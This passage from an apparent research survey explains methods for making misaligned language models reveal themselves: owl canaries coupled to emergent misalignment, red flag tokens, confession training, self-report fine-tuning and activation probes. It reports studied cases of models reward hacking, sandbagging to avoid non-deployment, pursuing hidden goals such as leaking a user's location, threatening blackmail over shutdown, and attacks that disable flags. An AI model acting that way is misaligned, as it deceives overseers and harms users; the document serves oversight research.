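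The coupling stays in the base weights after the adapter is removed, so someone who later fine-tunes the model could trigger the owl behavior without knowing it was there. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that a model can appear normal until a user's fine-tuning activates a behavior its maker planted.

### Five ways to write in capitals

To find out what the model had learned to respond to, the researcher put a trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into the capitals state in five ways and asked for its favorite animal:

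- starting the model's answer for it in capitals;
- adding a steering vector at layer 12, equal to the average difference in activations between text in capitals and normal text;
- showing it six sample exchanges in capitals;
- attaching a newly trained capitals adapter;
- telling it in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, to write in capitals.

Every method except the system prompt strongly brought out the owls. Since the new adapter worked, the coupling can't depend entirely on the adapter used in training. It doesn't need an adapter at all, because the steering vector, the sample exchanges and the started answer worked without any change to the weights.

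The researcher suspects that the system prompt failed because it leaves the model in its normal role. A helpful assistant can write in capitals when told to without changing character, but one that does so for no stated reason looks more like a different character. The explanation for inoculation prompting is similar: an instruction that accounts for bad behavior keeps it from spreading.

A simpler explanation is that the owls may depend on capitals already being present in the context or the activations, and that the model's role matters little. Under the system prompt, the model hasn't written anything in capitals when it starts to answer. The sample exchanges and the started answer put capitals in its context, and the steering vector and the adapter change its activations from the start. A longer conversation under the system prompt, with the animal question at the end, would help to separate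 the two explanations.

The canary's weak response to instructions helps avoid false alarms, since a customer who merely asks for capitals shouldn't trigger an investigation. But it also weakens detection, because instructions can make a model misbehave too, and a canary that doesn't react to them would miss those cases.

### Owls and bad financial advice

The researcher then repeated the procedure on the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, replacing the capitals adapter with one trained on bad financial advice, a kind of data that causes emergent misalignment. After the training, new adapters trained on the same financial data had an average owl rate of 91.7%. Adapters trained on two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment had rates of 64.2% and 74.2%.

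The lower figures are more informative because they come from datasets whose adapters the model had never trained with. At least part of the coupling must therefore depend on something the different kinds of bad data have in common, which the researcher takes to be a generally misaligned persona.

The datasets may also share a less interesting feature, the form of the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on harmful answers in 12 combinations of subject and task. Misalignment spread easily between subjects, such as from finance to medicine, but less easily between tasks, such as from advice to summaries. If the two other datasets also consisted of bad advice, they were an easier test than misaligned summaries or critiques would be.

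The results don't include an owl rate for the trained model without an adapter, or for the same model after harmless fine-tuning. The researcher says only that the model behaves normally on its own. Without those rates, nobody can calculate how often the canary would raise a false alarm. The 1.3% that Nief and colleagues measured on the unmodified model can serve as a rough substitute, but they used different questions and a model that had never learned the coupling.

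Suppose an overseer asks a fine-tuned model for its favorite animal five times. At an owl rate of 64.2%, the chance that five independent answers all miss the owl is

(1 − 0.642)⁵ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. With the substitute rate of 1.3% for clean models, the overseer can compare two rules:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Misaligned models missed | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one owl in five answers | 0.6% | 6.3% |
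| At least two owls in five answers | 5.9% | 0.2% |

The second rule would be better for a company that screens thousands of customers' models, most of them harmless. Asking more questions can reduce both kinds of error, but only if the company also raises the threshold. With ten questions and an alarm at three or more owls, the company would miss about 0.6% of misaligned models and flag about 0.02% of clean ones.

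This arithmetic assumes that every misaligned model names owls 64.2% of the time, but that rate is an average, and the researcher found more variation on the two other datasets than on the financial one. Suppose half the adapters made the model name owls in 95% of answers and the other half in 33.4%. The average would still be 64.2%, but five questions would miss about 6.6% of the models, 11 times as many as if the rate were uniform.

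In the extreme case, 64.2% of the adapters always bring out the owls and the rest never do, so a developer would miss 35.8% of the models whether they asked five questions or five thousand. Variation between adapters can't bring the miss rate for five questions below 0.6%, because the average of (1 − p)⁵ over many models is at least (1 − p)⁵ at the average p. More questions only reduce the effect of chance within one model. To learn how often the coupling fails completely, a developer has to fine-tune many separate models and look at the worst of them.

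The kind of misbehavior is a more serious limitation. These models have 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the larger one misbehaved because it was trained on bad advice. A more capable model might deceive its overseers to reach some goal, without any such training and perhaps without anything like the persona that bad advice produces. The system prompt result makes this a concern. If the owls don't appear when a model uses capitals in its normal role, they might not appear when a model cheats in its normal role either.

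### Couplings learned from documents

A second team has created couplings with a different method, which makes it less likely that the owl result is a fluke. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated behaviors, mixed with ordinary web text. One character loves owls and acacia trees. Another is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. A third, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends.

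Reading documents about a character did not by itself make the models act like it. After the researchers fine-tuned them on question-and-answer pairs that showed only one of the character's two behaviors, the other appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to relevant questions. A model fine-tuned only to explain science like a rubber duck started telling users to let their friendships fade. Models given the same fine-tuning without reading the documents never showed the second behavior.

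Hahm and colleagues also ran the kind of control that the owl experiment needs. They fine-tuned the models on a similar behavior, such as a love of cats instead of owls, and checked whether the second behavior still appeared. It did in 0% to 10% of answers, with the highest rates when chemistry replaced quantum mechanics (10%) and eagles replaced owls (9%). A canary that appeared 10% of the time after fine-tuning on something other than its trigger would cause many false alarms, so a developer would want to test the traits closest to the trigger first.

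System prompts worked much better here. When the prompt asked for one behavior, the other appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. The documents may have taught the models facts about a character, which a description of that character can elicit, while the frozen adapter ties the owls more closely to a particular internal state. Combining the two methods might therefore cover misbehavior that comes from prompts as well as from fine-tuning.

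Couplings from documents can also form chains. The researchers added documents about a new character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document mentioned both rubber ducks and whisky, but after fine-tuning on the rubber duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers. Such a chain could help a canary cover kinds of misbehavior that its designer never included. It could also trigger the canary in a harmless model if some innocent trait is linked to the same misbehavior.

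The direction of the link also matters. A canary should appear when a model becomes misaligned, but in their main experiments, Hahm and colleagues trained a harmless habit and a harmful one appeared. If a planted link worked both ways, a zoo that fine-tuned a chatbot to be enthusiastic about owls might make it misaligned. The frozen-adapter method trains the link only from misalignment to owls, but the owl experiments didn't test whether training a model to love owls makes it misaligned. A developer should run that test before using such a canary.

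### Taking a coupling apart

The researcher who ran the owl experiments also used a related method to weaken emergent misalignment itself. The aim was a model that still behaves well in general after being trained on bad medical advice. Each of five rounds began by training a new adapter on such advice. The base model then answered non-medical prompts, with the adapter attached in some batches and detached in others. Training adjusted the base weights to reduce the KL divergence between the model's word probabilities and those of the original model. In effect, this trained the base weights to cancel the adapter's influence outside medicine.

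The researcher then measured how often new adapters led to misaligned answers, both in general and on the subject of their training data:

| Harmful training data | General, before | General, after | Same subject, before | Same subject, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26% | 11% | 56% | 46% |
| Financial | 50.9% | 26% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| Extreme sports | 21.5% | 8.9% | 89.5% | 90.8% |

General misalignment fell by about half or more in every row, including for two kinds of data that the procedure never used. This is a good result for protecting against accidents, because a company that unknowingly fine-tunes on flawed data would get a model with a narrower problem.

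However, as with inoculation prompting, an overseer loses a warning sign. The financial and sports models still gave bad advice about 90% of the time on the subjects they were trained on. A canary could replace the lost warning, but the owls seem to depend partly on the same misaligned persona, so if the procedure keeps that persona from appearing, it might suppress the owls too. A developer who wants both protections would have to count the owls again after the last round.

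The experiment also shows that couplings are not permanent. Hahm and colleagues report that making a model unlearn the second behavior can keep it from appearing, but only somebody who knows which behavior to target can do this. Someone who controls the weights could presumably weaken a planted coupling through further training, particularly if they know what the canary is, which is another reason to keep it secret.

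### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

Every misalignment test of the owl canary used a LoRA adapter as the trigger. This could be a problem, because subliminal learning, another surprising effect, seems to depend on adapters. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a "teacher" model's preference by training on text the teacher wrote about something unrelated. For example, a teacher told to love owls continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard anything that isn't a number and train a copy of the original model on the rest, and the copy starts to prefer owls.

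Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning works only when the LoRA adapter has a suitable rank. The student's preference for owls was 0.8% at rank 2, 21.4% at rank 64 and 2.1% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the effect disappeared. The rank 64 student also named owls in only 1.6% of answers when the system prompt called it ChatGPT instead of Qwen. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA settings and context.

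These results also show how an owl canary could raise a false alarm. A developer might train a new model on text from an owl-loving one and pass on the love of owls without any misalignment. The misalignment can also transfer without the canary. Askin and colleagues showed that misalignment passes from teacher to student even when the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores its words. They used only LoRA adapters, so their results don't show whether full fine-tuning would prevent this transfer.

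Unlike in subliminal learning, the owl canary's coupling is in the base model's own weights, and only the trigger was an adapter. The capitals test showed that such a coupling can respond to prompts and steering. It is still uncertain whether full fine-tuning on harmful data puts the model into a state that triggers the canary.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared adapter training with full fine-tuning, though without a canary. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and asked it questions unrelated to programming. With adapters, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Broad misalignment was more common with smaller adapters, at 10.4% for rank 1 and 1.3% for rank 64. They suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens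 a misaligned persona that the model already has, while full fine-tuning can teach the skill without the persona. If so, a canary attached to the persona would miss a model that had learned only to write insecure code.

Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, by contrast, led to about 22% misaligned answers in the 32-billion-parameter model and 24% in the 7-billion-parameter version, which is the same size as the owl model. Emergent misalignment can therefore occur without LoRA, so a canary would at least have misalignment to detect.

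But the misaligned state may not be the same one inside the model. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the 7-billion-parameter model away from the misaligned persona during full fine-tuning on medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. If misalignment arose only through the persona, they should have fallen. A model that behaves similarly through a different internal mechanism might never mention owls. A direct test would be to fine-tune all the weights of the owl model, once on harmful advice and once on good advice, and compare how often the two resulting models mention owls.

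## Flag tokens and self-reports

A canary behavior marks a whole model, while other signatures mark individual acts. Some appear during the act, such as a special token in a harmful answer, so the overseer only has to read the output. Others are reports the model gives afterwards, which depend on someone asking a question that covers what went wrong.

### The red flag token

Xhonneux and colleagues took a token that the model's vocabulary had reserved but never used, and trained the model to produce it in harmful answers. Each harmful training example is a request with a harmful answer. A program picks a random position i in the answer, usually near the start, and inserts the flag there. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

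L = a·L_flag + b·D_after + c·D_harmless

- L_flag is the sum of −log p(flag) over the positions in the harmful answer up to i. It is small when the model gives the flag a high probability at those positions. For two of the models, the sum skips the first few tokens, because a model that learns to flag immediately is mostly judging the request and may flag its own refusals.
- D_after is the KL divergence between what the trained model writes after the flag and what the original model would have written there without one. It prevents the flag from changing the rest of the answer.
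- D_harmless is the KL divergence from the original model on ordinary requests. It protects the model's usefulness and keeps the flag out of acceptable answers.

None of these terms makes harmful text more likely, so a developer can add the flag to a model that already refuses harmful requests without training it to comply.

In half of the training cases, the researchers hid the request and the text before the flag when they calculated D_after. The model had to continue the answer from the flag alone, which it could do only if its internal representation of the flag carried information about the answer. This could strengthen the coupling by giving the flag a use inside the model. They had little computing power to compare such choices, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

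The provider can read the flag's probability at each step, without waiting for the model to write the flag, and block the answer if the probability passes a threshold. The threshold was 0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5 and 0.01 for Mistral v3. A token with a probability of one in a thousand would rarely appear in the text, so a search of the output alone would miss most of these flags.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the three models on 159 harmful requests and counted a success if the model refused or the flag passed its threshold. The success rate therefore overstates the flag's detection rate, because it also counts refusals, which involve no misbehavior to detect. But the models with the flag did better than the originals under attack, which means the flag caught harmful answers that refusal training had let through.

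On all three models, refusals and flags together stopped nearly all attacks that a user could carry out through a provider's interface. Attacks on the models' internals were more successful. One of them disabled the flags of Mistral and Phi, though not Llama's, so a model can produce harmful output without the flag. Although each training example contained only one exchange, the flag's probability rose just as clearly when a harmful request followed up to about 2,000 tokens of harmless chat.

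### Attaching the flag after fine-tuning

A customer who can fine-tune a model through the provider's interface may remove both its safety training and its flag. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore stored the weight changes that produce the flag in a LoRA adapter. After the customer finishes fine-tuning, the provider adds the adapter to the resulting model, once or several times.

They tried this on a Llama model that had become compliant after training on about 100 harmful examples. The adapter restored much of the flag's ability to detect harmful answers, though catching more of them also meant more false alarms. An adapter trained to put the flag only at the start of an answer did much worse. In a separate test, the flag adapter had little effect on the math skill a model had gained from fine-tuning, so a provider could attach it to every customer's model without knowing which customers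 mean harm.

This works because the provider still runs the model. A person who has downloaded the weights can simply leave the adapter off.

### Harmfulness tags during pretraining

A developer can also teach the association much earlier. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added a tag for potentially unsafe content to the pretraining data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They inserted the tag at random positions in passages that a classifier had rated unsafe, and never in safe passages. Tags amounting to 5% of a passage's length worked better than 3% or 10%. Including a small share of tagged answers in later instruction training preserved the association.

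A program uses the tag to steer the model. At each step of an answer, it considers several possible continuations and calculates how likely the tag is to follow each one. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag and chooses the most fluent of the rest.

To test whether the association lasts, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless math problems and then sent them harmful requests. About 8% of attacks succeeded on the model that had seen tags from the start of training, compared with about 30% on a model that had seen them only during instruction training. They conclude that an association learned in fine-tuning is brittle.

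The comparison may overstate the benefit of starting early. The second model reportedly had standard pretraining, while the first also learned from rewritten, safer versions of harmful web pages and from texts that explain why certain things are wrong. Those changes to the data, without tags, reduced successful attacks from 38.8% to 20.0%. If the second model lacked them, they could account for much of the gap.

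Steering with the tag will probably also make it less useful as an alarm. The program removes continuations that are likely to carry the tag, so any harmful answers that get through will tend to be ones where the tag was improbable.

### Paying a model to tag its misbehavior

Both methods need examples of harmful text, which is easier to collect than examples of a model deceiving its overseers. A proposal posted online in January 2026 would use reinforcement learning instead. The model gets a "misalignment token" that it can attach to its own bad answers, and the reward depends on whether it does:

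| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Good | +1 |
| Bad, with the token | 0 |
| Bad, without the token | −1 |

For example, a model that threatens blackmail when asked about being shut down would lose a point unless it tagged the threat.

The weakness is that the grader has to recognize a bad answer before it can subtract the point. Suppose the grader catches a bad, untagged answer with probability q and otherwise takes it for a good one. The expected reward for leaving out the tag is

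q(−1) + (1 − q)(+1) = 1 − 2q

Tagging earns 0, so it is the better choice only if q, the chance that the grader catches untagged misbehavior, is greater than one half. At q = 0.9, leaving out the tag earns −0.8 on average, so the model should learn to tag. At q = 0.2, leaving it out earns +0.6 on average, so the model should learn not to tag. The tag would then be reliable mainly for misbehavior that the grader usually catches without it.

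A developer could raise the penalty from 1 to c, and tagging a bad answer would then be the model's better option once q, the grader's chance of catching it, exceeds 1/(1 + c). With a penalty of 9, that threshold is only one in ten. But graders also mistake some good answers for bad ones. If a tagged good answer earns 0 too, the model's best strategy is to tag every good answer that has more than a 10% chance of looking bad to the grader, so a higher detection rate comes with more false alarms.

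The underlying problem is that one reward covers both the answer and the tag, so a model that earns extra reward by cheating has to give up that extra reward to report the cheating.

### Reasoning that mentions the cheat

Another option is to teach the model to produce the signature first and then leave it out of the reward. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) does this for reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score. The signature is a statement in the reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

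They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option A. The method, verbalization fine-tuning, has three steps:

1. Ask each question with and without the cue, and find cases where the cue changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it.
2. Have another model edit the reasoning from the version without the cue, so that it acknowledges the cue and ends with the wrong answer.
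3. Fine-tune the model on these edited examples, mixed with examples in which the cue had no effect and ordinary questions.

Turpin and colleagues used two cues for this training. They then ran reinforcement learning with seven cues and a flawed reward that paid for the wrong answer whenever a cue was present. The reward ignored the reasoning. These are the averages for the five cues that the fine-tuning had left out:

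| Preparation | Mentions the cue, before reinforcement learning | Mentions the cue, after | Undetected hacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The first two numeric columns give detection rates for answers that the cue influenced. The last gives the share of all answers that followed the cue without mentioning it. All three models learned to follow the cues at least 99% of the time, so the difference between them comes almost entirely from how often they mentioned the cues.

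Training a model to ignore cues made matters worse. Cheating fell at first, but the flawed reward brought it back, and the admissions didn't return. With verbalization fine-tuning, the detection rate more than doubled during reinforcement learning, although nobody rewarded the admissions. Turpin and colleagues suggest that mentioning the cue had become an easy way to reach the rewarded answer, so training reinforced the two together. This is encouraging for couplings in general, because optimization that neither rewards nor penalizes a signature can still strengthen it.

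False alarms are the main problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely mentioned a cue that had no effect on its answer, and its false alarm rate on the new cues was 3%. Late in training, it mentioned cues almost every time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of unaffected answers with no false alarm, fell to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the detection rate was 90% at that point, the false alarm rate must have been 76%. The researchers attribute this to their artificial setup, in which nearly every question had a cue that earned reward, and expect a more realistic mixture to avoid it.

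The admissions also became vaguer. Early ones often named both the answer the cue suggested and the answer the evidence supported, while later ones tended to mention only that there was a hint. When the reinforcement learning left out three of the cues, undetected hacks on those three came to 15%, still far below the unprepared model's 63%.

A model without such preparation may mention its hacks only occasionally. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (November 2026) compares models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning with models that hacked because an automatic search had optimized their prompt. It reports that the optimized prompts often described the hack in detail, while the models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning, and usually in passing.

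Turpin and colleagues tested hacks simple enough to carry out without reasoning. They warn that their method, which teaches a model to write about exploits, might lead it to discover complicated ones that it would otherwise have missed. They also advise against using the admissions to penalize models in training, since enough pressure teaches models to hide the hacks.

### Confessions

OpenAI's method rewards the answer and the confession separately. The confession is a second output, which the model produces after its answer when a system message asks for one. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. As OpenAI's *How confessions can keep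 language models honest* (2025) explains, a model that cheated on a test can admit it and keep the reward it got by cheating.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to make it cheat, make up facts, disobey instructions or scheme. On average, the model broke the rules and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is the rate of undetected misbehavior, P(M)(1 − P(S|M)), so the share of violations it did not confess must be higher. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

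One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length, and the judge often accepted the labels. During training, the judge got worse at detecting broken instructions in the answers. The same judge scored the confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly all of its violations.

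Confession training needs no correct labels, so a developer can run it alongside any reinforcement learning task, not only special safety exercises. It also works for models that write no reasoning before they answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compares a newer version of the model before and after this training. The model's reports changed little when it had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became more likely to report a failed objective. Before training, it had often written that it was unsure in those cases.

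### Is honesty the path of least resistance?

A model that can fool the judge about its answer could presumably fool it about its confession too. Barak and colleagues reply that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward for the confession. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing and a hack has a 50% chance, so the model should learn to hack. Even if a confession that denies the hack would also get past the judge half the time, the model should still admit the hack as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time. That should be likely, because the model can point to the line of code where it cheated, and checking a specific admission is easier than searching a whole answer for problems.

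In general, confessing earns more reward than denying when the judge is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial. If the judge catches 20% of false denials and accepts 95% of true admissions, the expected reward is 0.80 for denying and 0.95 for confessing. Under the misalignment-token proposal, the same 20% detection rate would have taught the model to hide its misbehavior.

Critics doubt that the argument extends to subtler misbehavior. An admission may be easy to check, but a claim that nothing is wrong is as hard to check as the original answer. One critic imagines a model that has tampered with a measurement in a way the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains the tampering, it gets full marks 95% of the time, because the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the confession and marking it wrong. If it instead confesses only to a few trivial faults,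 it gets full marks 99.9% of the time.

The critic suggests a bonus for the worst true thing in the confession. With an ordinary reward of 1, a bonus B gives the truth a higher expected reward when 0.95(1 + B) is greater than 0.999, so a bonus of about 0.05 is enough. If the judge has only a 20% chance of understanding the tampering, the bonus has to be about 4. OpenAI's researchers are trying a judge with more computing power than the model, and a heavy penalty for confessions that leave out tampering. In the critic's example, the penalty would have to be about 49 times the ordinary reward, because the judge would so rarely apply it.

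A second objection is that the judge may be biased. A model can learn to report what it did or to report what the judge would conclude from reading the transcript. Both earn the reward when the judge is right, but only the second does when the judge is wrong. More training would therefore favor the second, and the reports would look most honest where the judge is deceived. Defenders answer that the model doesn't know how the judge will evaluate it, so guessing the judge's conclusion also has drawbacks. They also suggest training on cheats that the developer arranged and can therefore recognize, although a model might learn to confess only in situations that look arranged.

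The letter-writing experiment supports OpenAI in cases where a judge can easily verify the admission once someone points out the problem, for example by counting the words in a sentence. It doesn't cover the critics' examples, in which the judge has no such easy check. A confession also addresses only the questions in the request, so Barak and colleagues recommend it as a complement to reading the model's reasoning, which may reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about.

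### Confusion and concealment

A model may fail to confess because it doesn't know it did anything wrong or because it is hiding something. OpenAI attributes almost all missing confessions to confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed a mistake. If that is right, the method works best on deliberate misbehavior, the kind that matters most for safety.

An independent attempt to reproduce the letter-writing result with Qwen3-8B offers a way to tell lying from miscounting. In a second version of the confession request, the researcher told untrained models to number every word before reporting on their sentences. This eliminated most of the false reports, so most of them had come from miscounting. The test would be less conclusive with a more capable model, which could infer from the instruction to count that the overseer can check its report.

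The reproduction found that confessions became more honest over 100 training steps, even when the prompt added social or performance pressure to look successful. An instruction to report full compliance reduced honest confessions to about 3%. A word-counting program scored the confessions, so the experiment shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to confess, but doesn't test whether it would still learn to confess honestly with a weak judge. The researcher also couldn't get the model to produce false word counts through training, so the prompt had to ask for a count after each sentence. Many of the wrong counts may therefore have been honest mistakes.

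OpenAI's results on sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, are harder to explain by confusion. In this evaluation, the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. Confession training improved results on most other evaluations, but here it made the model less likely to confess fully. Barak and colleagues read the failures and found that most were borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit.

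The model confessed to giving wrong answers but not to doing so to avoid the consequences of a good score. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the definition of the misbehavior includes the motive. The motive matters because an overseer who learns only about the wrong answers could easily mistake them for a lack of ability. A model may also be unable to report its motive accurately, but the overseer can check it by running the same test without the deployment rule. If the score rises, the rule influenced the answers, regardless of what the model confessed.

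### Self-report fine-tuning

Confession training uses reinforcement learning on the misbehavior itself or something close to it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) instead asked whether a model could learn to admit serious misbehavior from trivial examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 examples made from 385 school-level questions. The assistant answers each question correctly in one example and falsely in another. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. None of the examples involve hidden goals.

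For the test, they gave the model long tasks of 20 to 150 turns. Its instructions contained a goal and an order to keep that goal secret. One goal was to share the user's location with an outside address while planning a day trip, and another was to book only American Airlines despite much higher prices. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

They report an F1 score, which combines the detection rate (R) with precision (P), the share of admissions that are true:

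F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The fine-tuned model scored 0.98, with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. The original model scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden goal. Half of the transcripts contained a hidden goal, so precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where they are presumably rare.

Further questions elicited 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. On three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story did not worsen the result. The wording of the questions did affect the answers, with models admitting hidden goals and broken rules more readily than harm. Opening with a multiple-choice question also worked better than asking directly what the secret goal was.

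The 770 trivial admissions apparently generalize so widely only because the model learns to make the mistakes as well as admit them. When Li and colleagues put the false answers into the conversation and trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed no details of its hidden goals on any task. Instructing the model to give false answers during training partly restored the effect. This fits the January proposal's suggestion to add the token to bad answers the model already gives, rather than to bad answers written for the purpose.

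The admissions also have to match what the model believes. Li and colleagues collected very hard questions to which the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Training it to call these answers false mostly failed to make it honest about hidden goals, while training it to call them true worked much better. So the fine-tuning seems to make the model conceal less without correcting its mistaken beliefs, and a model that sincerely misjudges its own conduct would still give a false report.

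The detection result measures whether the model reports having received a hidden goal, which it carried out in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. Some of the model's honesty may also be disobedience, because the order to keep the goal secret came from the system prompt, and fine-tuning made the model less obedient to system prompts. When system and user instructions conflicted, it followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause of the honesty. After fine-tuning, the model was just as willing to pursue its hidden goals and just as good at escaping a monitor.

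To avoid such side effects, they also left the working model unchanged and had the fine-tuned model answer questions about the working model's transcripts. Detection fell only slightly, but the answers contained fewer details and the cover story worked on every task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a similar setup, with an honest persona in a LoRA adapter that is off while the model works. Training the persona then can't change the working model's behavior, but the overseer has to attach the adapter and question the persona.

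Self-report fine-tuning and verbalization fine-tuning both teach models to make simple admissions, which generalize to misbehavior that wasn't in the training. After verbalization fine-tuning, a model admits misbehavior as it works without being asked, so the overseer doesn't need to suspect anything, but this has been shown only for cues similar to those in training. Self-report fine-tuning generalizes to very different misbehavior, provided that someone asks the model about it. In both cases, the information to be reported was in the model's prompt. A goal acquired through training is harder to report because there may be no text for the model to repeat.

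### Reporting behavior learned in training

An introspection adapter is a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviors, such as downplaying fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in every context. They then trained one adapter that can be attached to any of these models to make it describe its behavior when asked.

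The adapter also worked on models it wasn't trained on. It elicited some correct descriptions from 50 of the 56 models in AuditBench, which have hidden behaviors and were trained not to confess them. An automated investigator with the adapter identified the hidden behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool. However, each investigation allowed ten guesses, so even successful investigations would have included many wrong ones.

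The adapter was worse at revealing underlying goals. One model had learned 52 odd habits that all served the goal of getting a high score from the system grading it. The adapter got the model to report 16 of the habits but never the goal. Similarly, the sandbagging model in OpenAI's test reported that its answers were wrong but not why. On two models that secretly underperformed, 33.0% of reports mentioned something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of reports from AuditBench models that didn't sandbag.

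Shenoy and colleagues call false reports a major limitation. With the adapter attached, the original model often described behaviors from the adapter's training that it didn't have. Some of this may come from Llama itself. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the same Llama model without any adapter was asked 40 questions about each of four AuditBench traits it had never learned, including self-promotion and making up citations. It reported having each trait in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

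Detail doesn't necessarily make a confession more credible. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a control model with no planted misbehavior that still confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals, such as maximizing engagement or collecting data. The wording of the question largely determined which goals it named. Models with planted misbehavior confessed at rates that varied greatly with the behavior and the question. An overseer therefore needs to also ask a clean copy of the same model each question, and to treat an admission as evidence only if the clean copy rarely makes it.

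## Activation signatures built in by training

Tokens and confessions help an overseer only when the model writes them. Activations are available for every answer, even if no one questions the model. An overseer can search them for a pattern that already accompanies misbehavior, or a developer can train the model to produce a pattern chosen in advance when it misbehaves.

### Finding a pattern or building one

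To see how a linear probe scores an answer, suppose that a model had only two activations, instead of thousands per token at each layer, and that training the probe on labeled examples gave the weights w = (2, −1):

| | Activations x | Score wᵀx | Score converted to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | (3, 1) | 2×3 − 1×1 = 5 | 0.99 |
| Acceptable answer | (1, 3) | 2×1 − 1×3 = −1 | 0.27 |

The last column is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the harmful answer.

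A developer can build a signature into a model by choosing weights w, or a group of neurons, and then training the model until its harmful answers score high on them. This differs from finding a signature, where the developer leaves the model unchanged and looks for weights w that separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Building a signature can widen the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless answers, but the model may learn the pattern only for the kinds of harm in its training examples.

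Found signatures can work well, as the toxic persona pattern did. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to models that reason in writing before they answer, and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the final answer would be safe. A probe trained on activations from 100 examples did better than GPT-4.1 and a group of graduate students, all of whom read the reasoning text. In a larger comparison on one model, the probe's F1 scores for identifying safe answers were 69 to 74 out of 100 on three benchmarks, while the best text-based method scored 52 to 65. The probe's advantage was less clear on two other models, where a text classifier matched or beat it on a measure that covers all thresholds.

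Anthropic tested a probe on a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. The probe used the difference in activations between answering "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" It almost perfectly separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts, even though it was built without any examples of insecure code. Anthropic left open whether such probes would work on a model that became deceptive without being trained to.

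### Trapdoors in image classifiers

An early signature built into activations protected image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that cause a wrong label. An attacker usually finds these changes with a program that searches for the easiest way to get the label they want. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, planted an even easier way, which they call a trapdoor:

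1. Choose a label to protect and a faint pattern, such as a square of 6 by 6 pixels blended into the picture at 10% strength.
2. Add the pattern to randomly chosen training pictures, give them the protected label, and train the classifier on these and on normal pictures. The pattern becomes a shortcut to the label.
3. Run many pictures with the pattern through the classifier and store their average activations just before the output. This average, S, is the signature.
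4. Compare the activations x of each new picture with S, and flag the picture if they are too similar.

They measure similarity by the angle between the two lists of numbers:

similarity = xᵀS / (|x| |S|)

If S were (2, 1), activations of (3, 1) would have a similarity of 0.99 and activations of (1, 3) a similarity of 0.71. A threshold of 0.9 would flag only the first.

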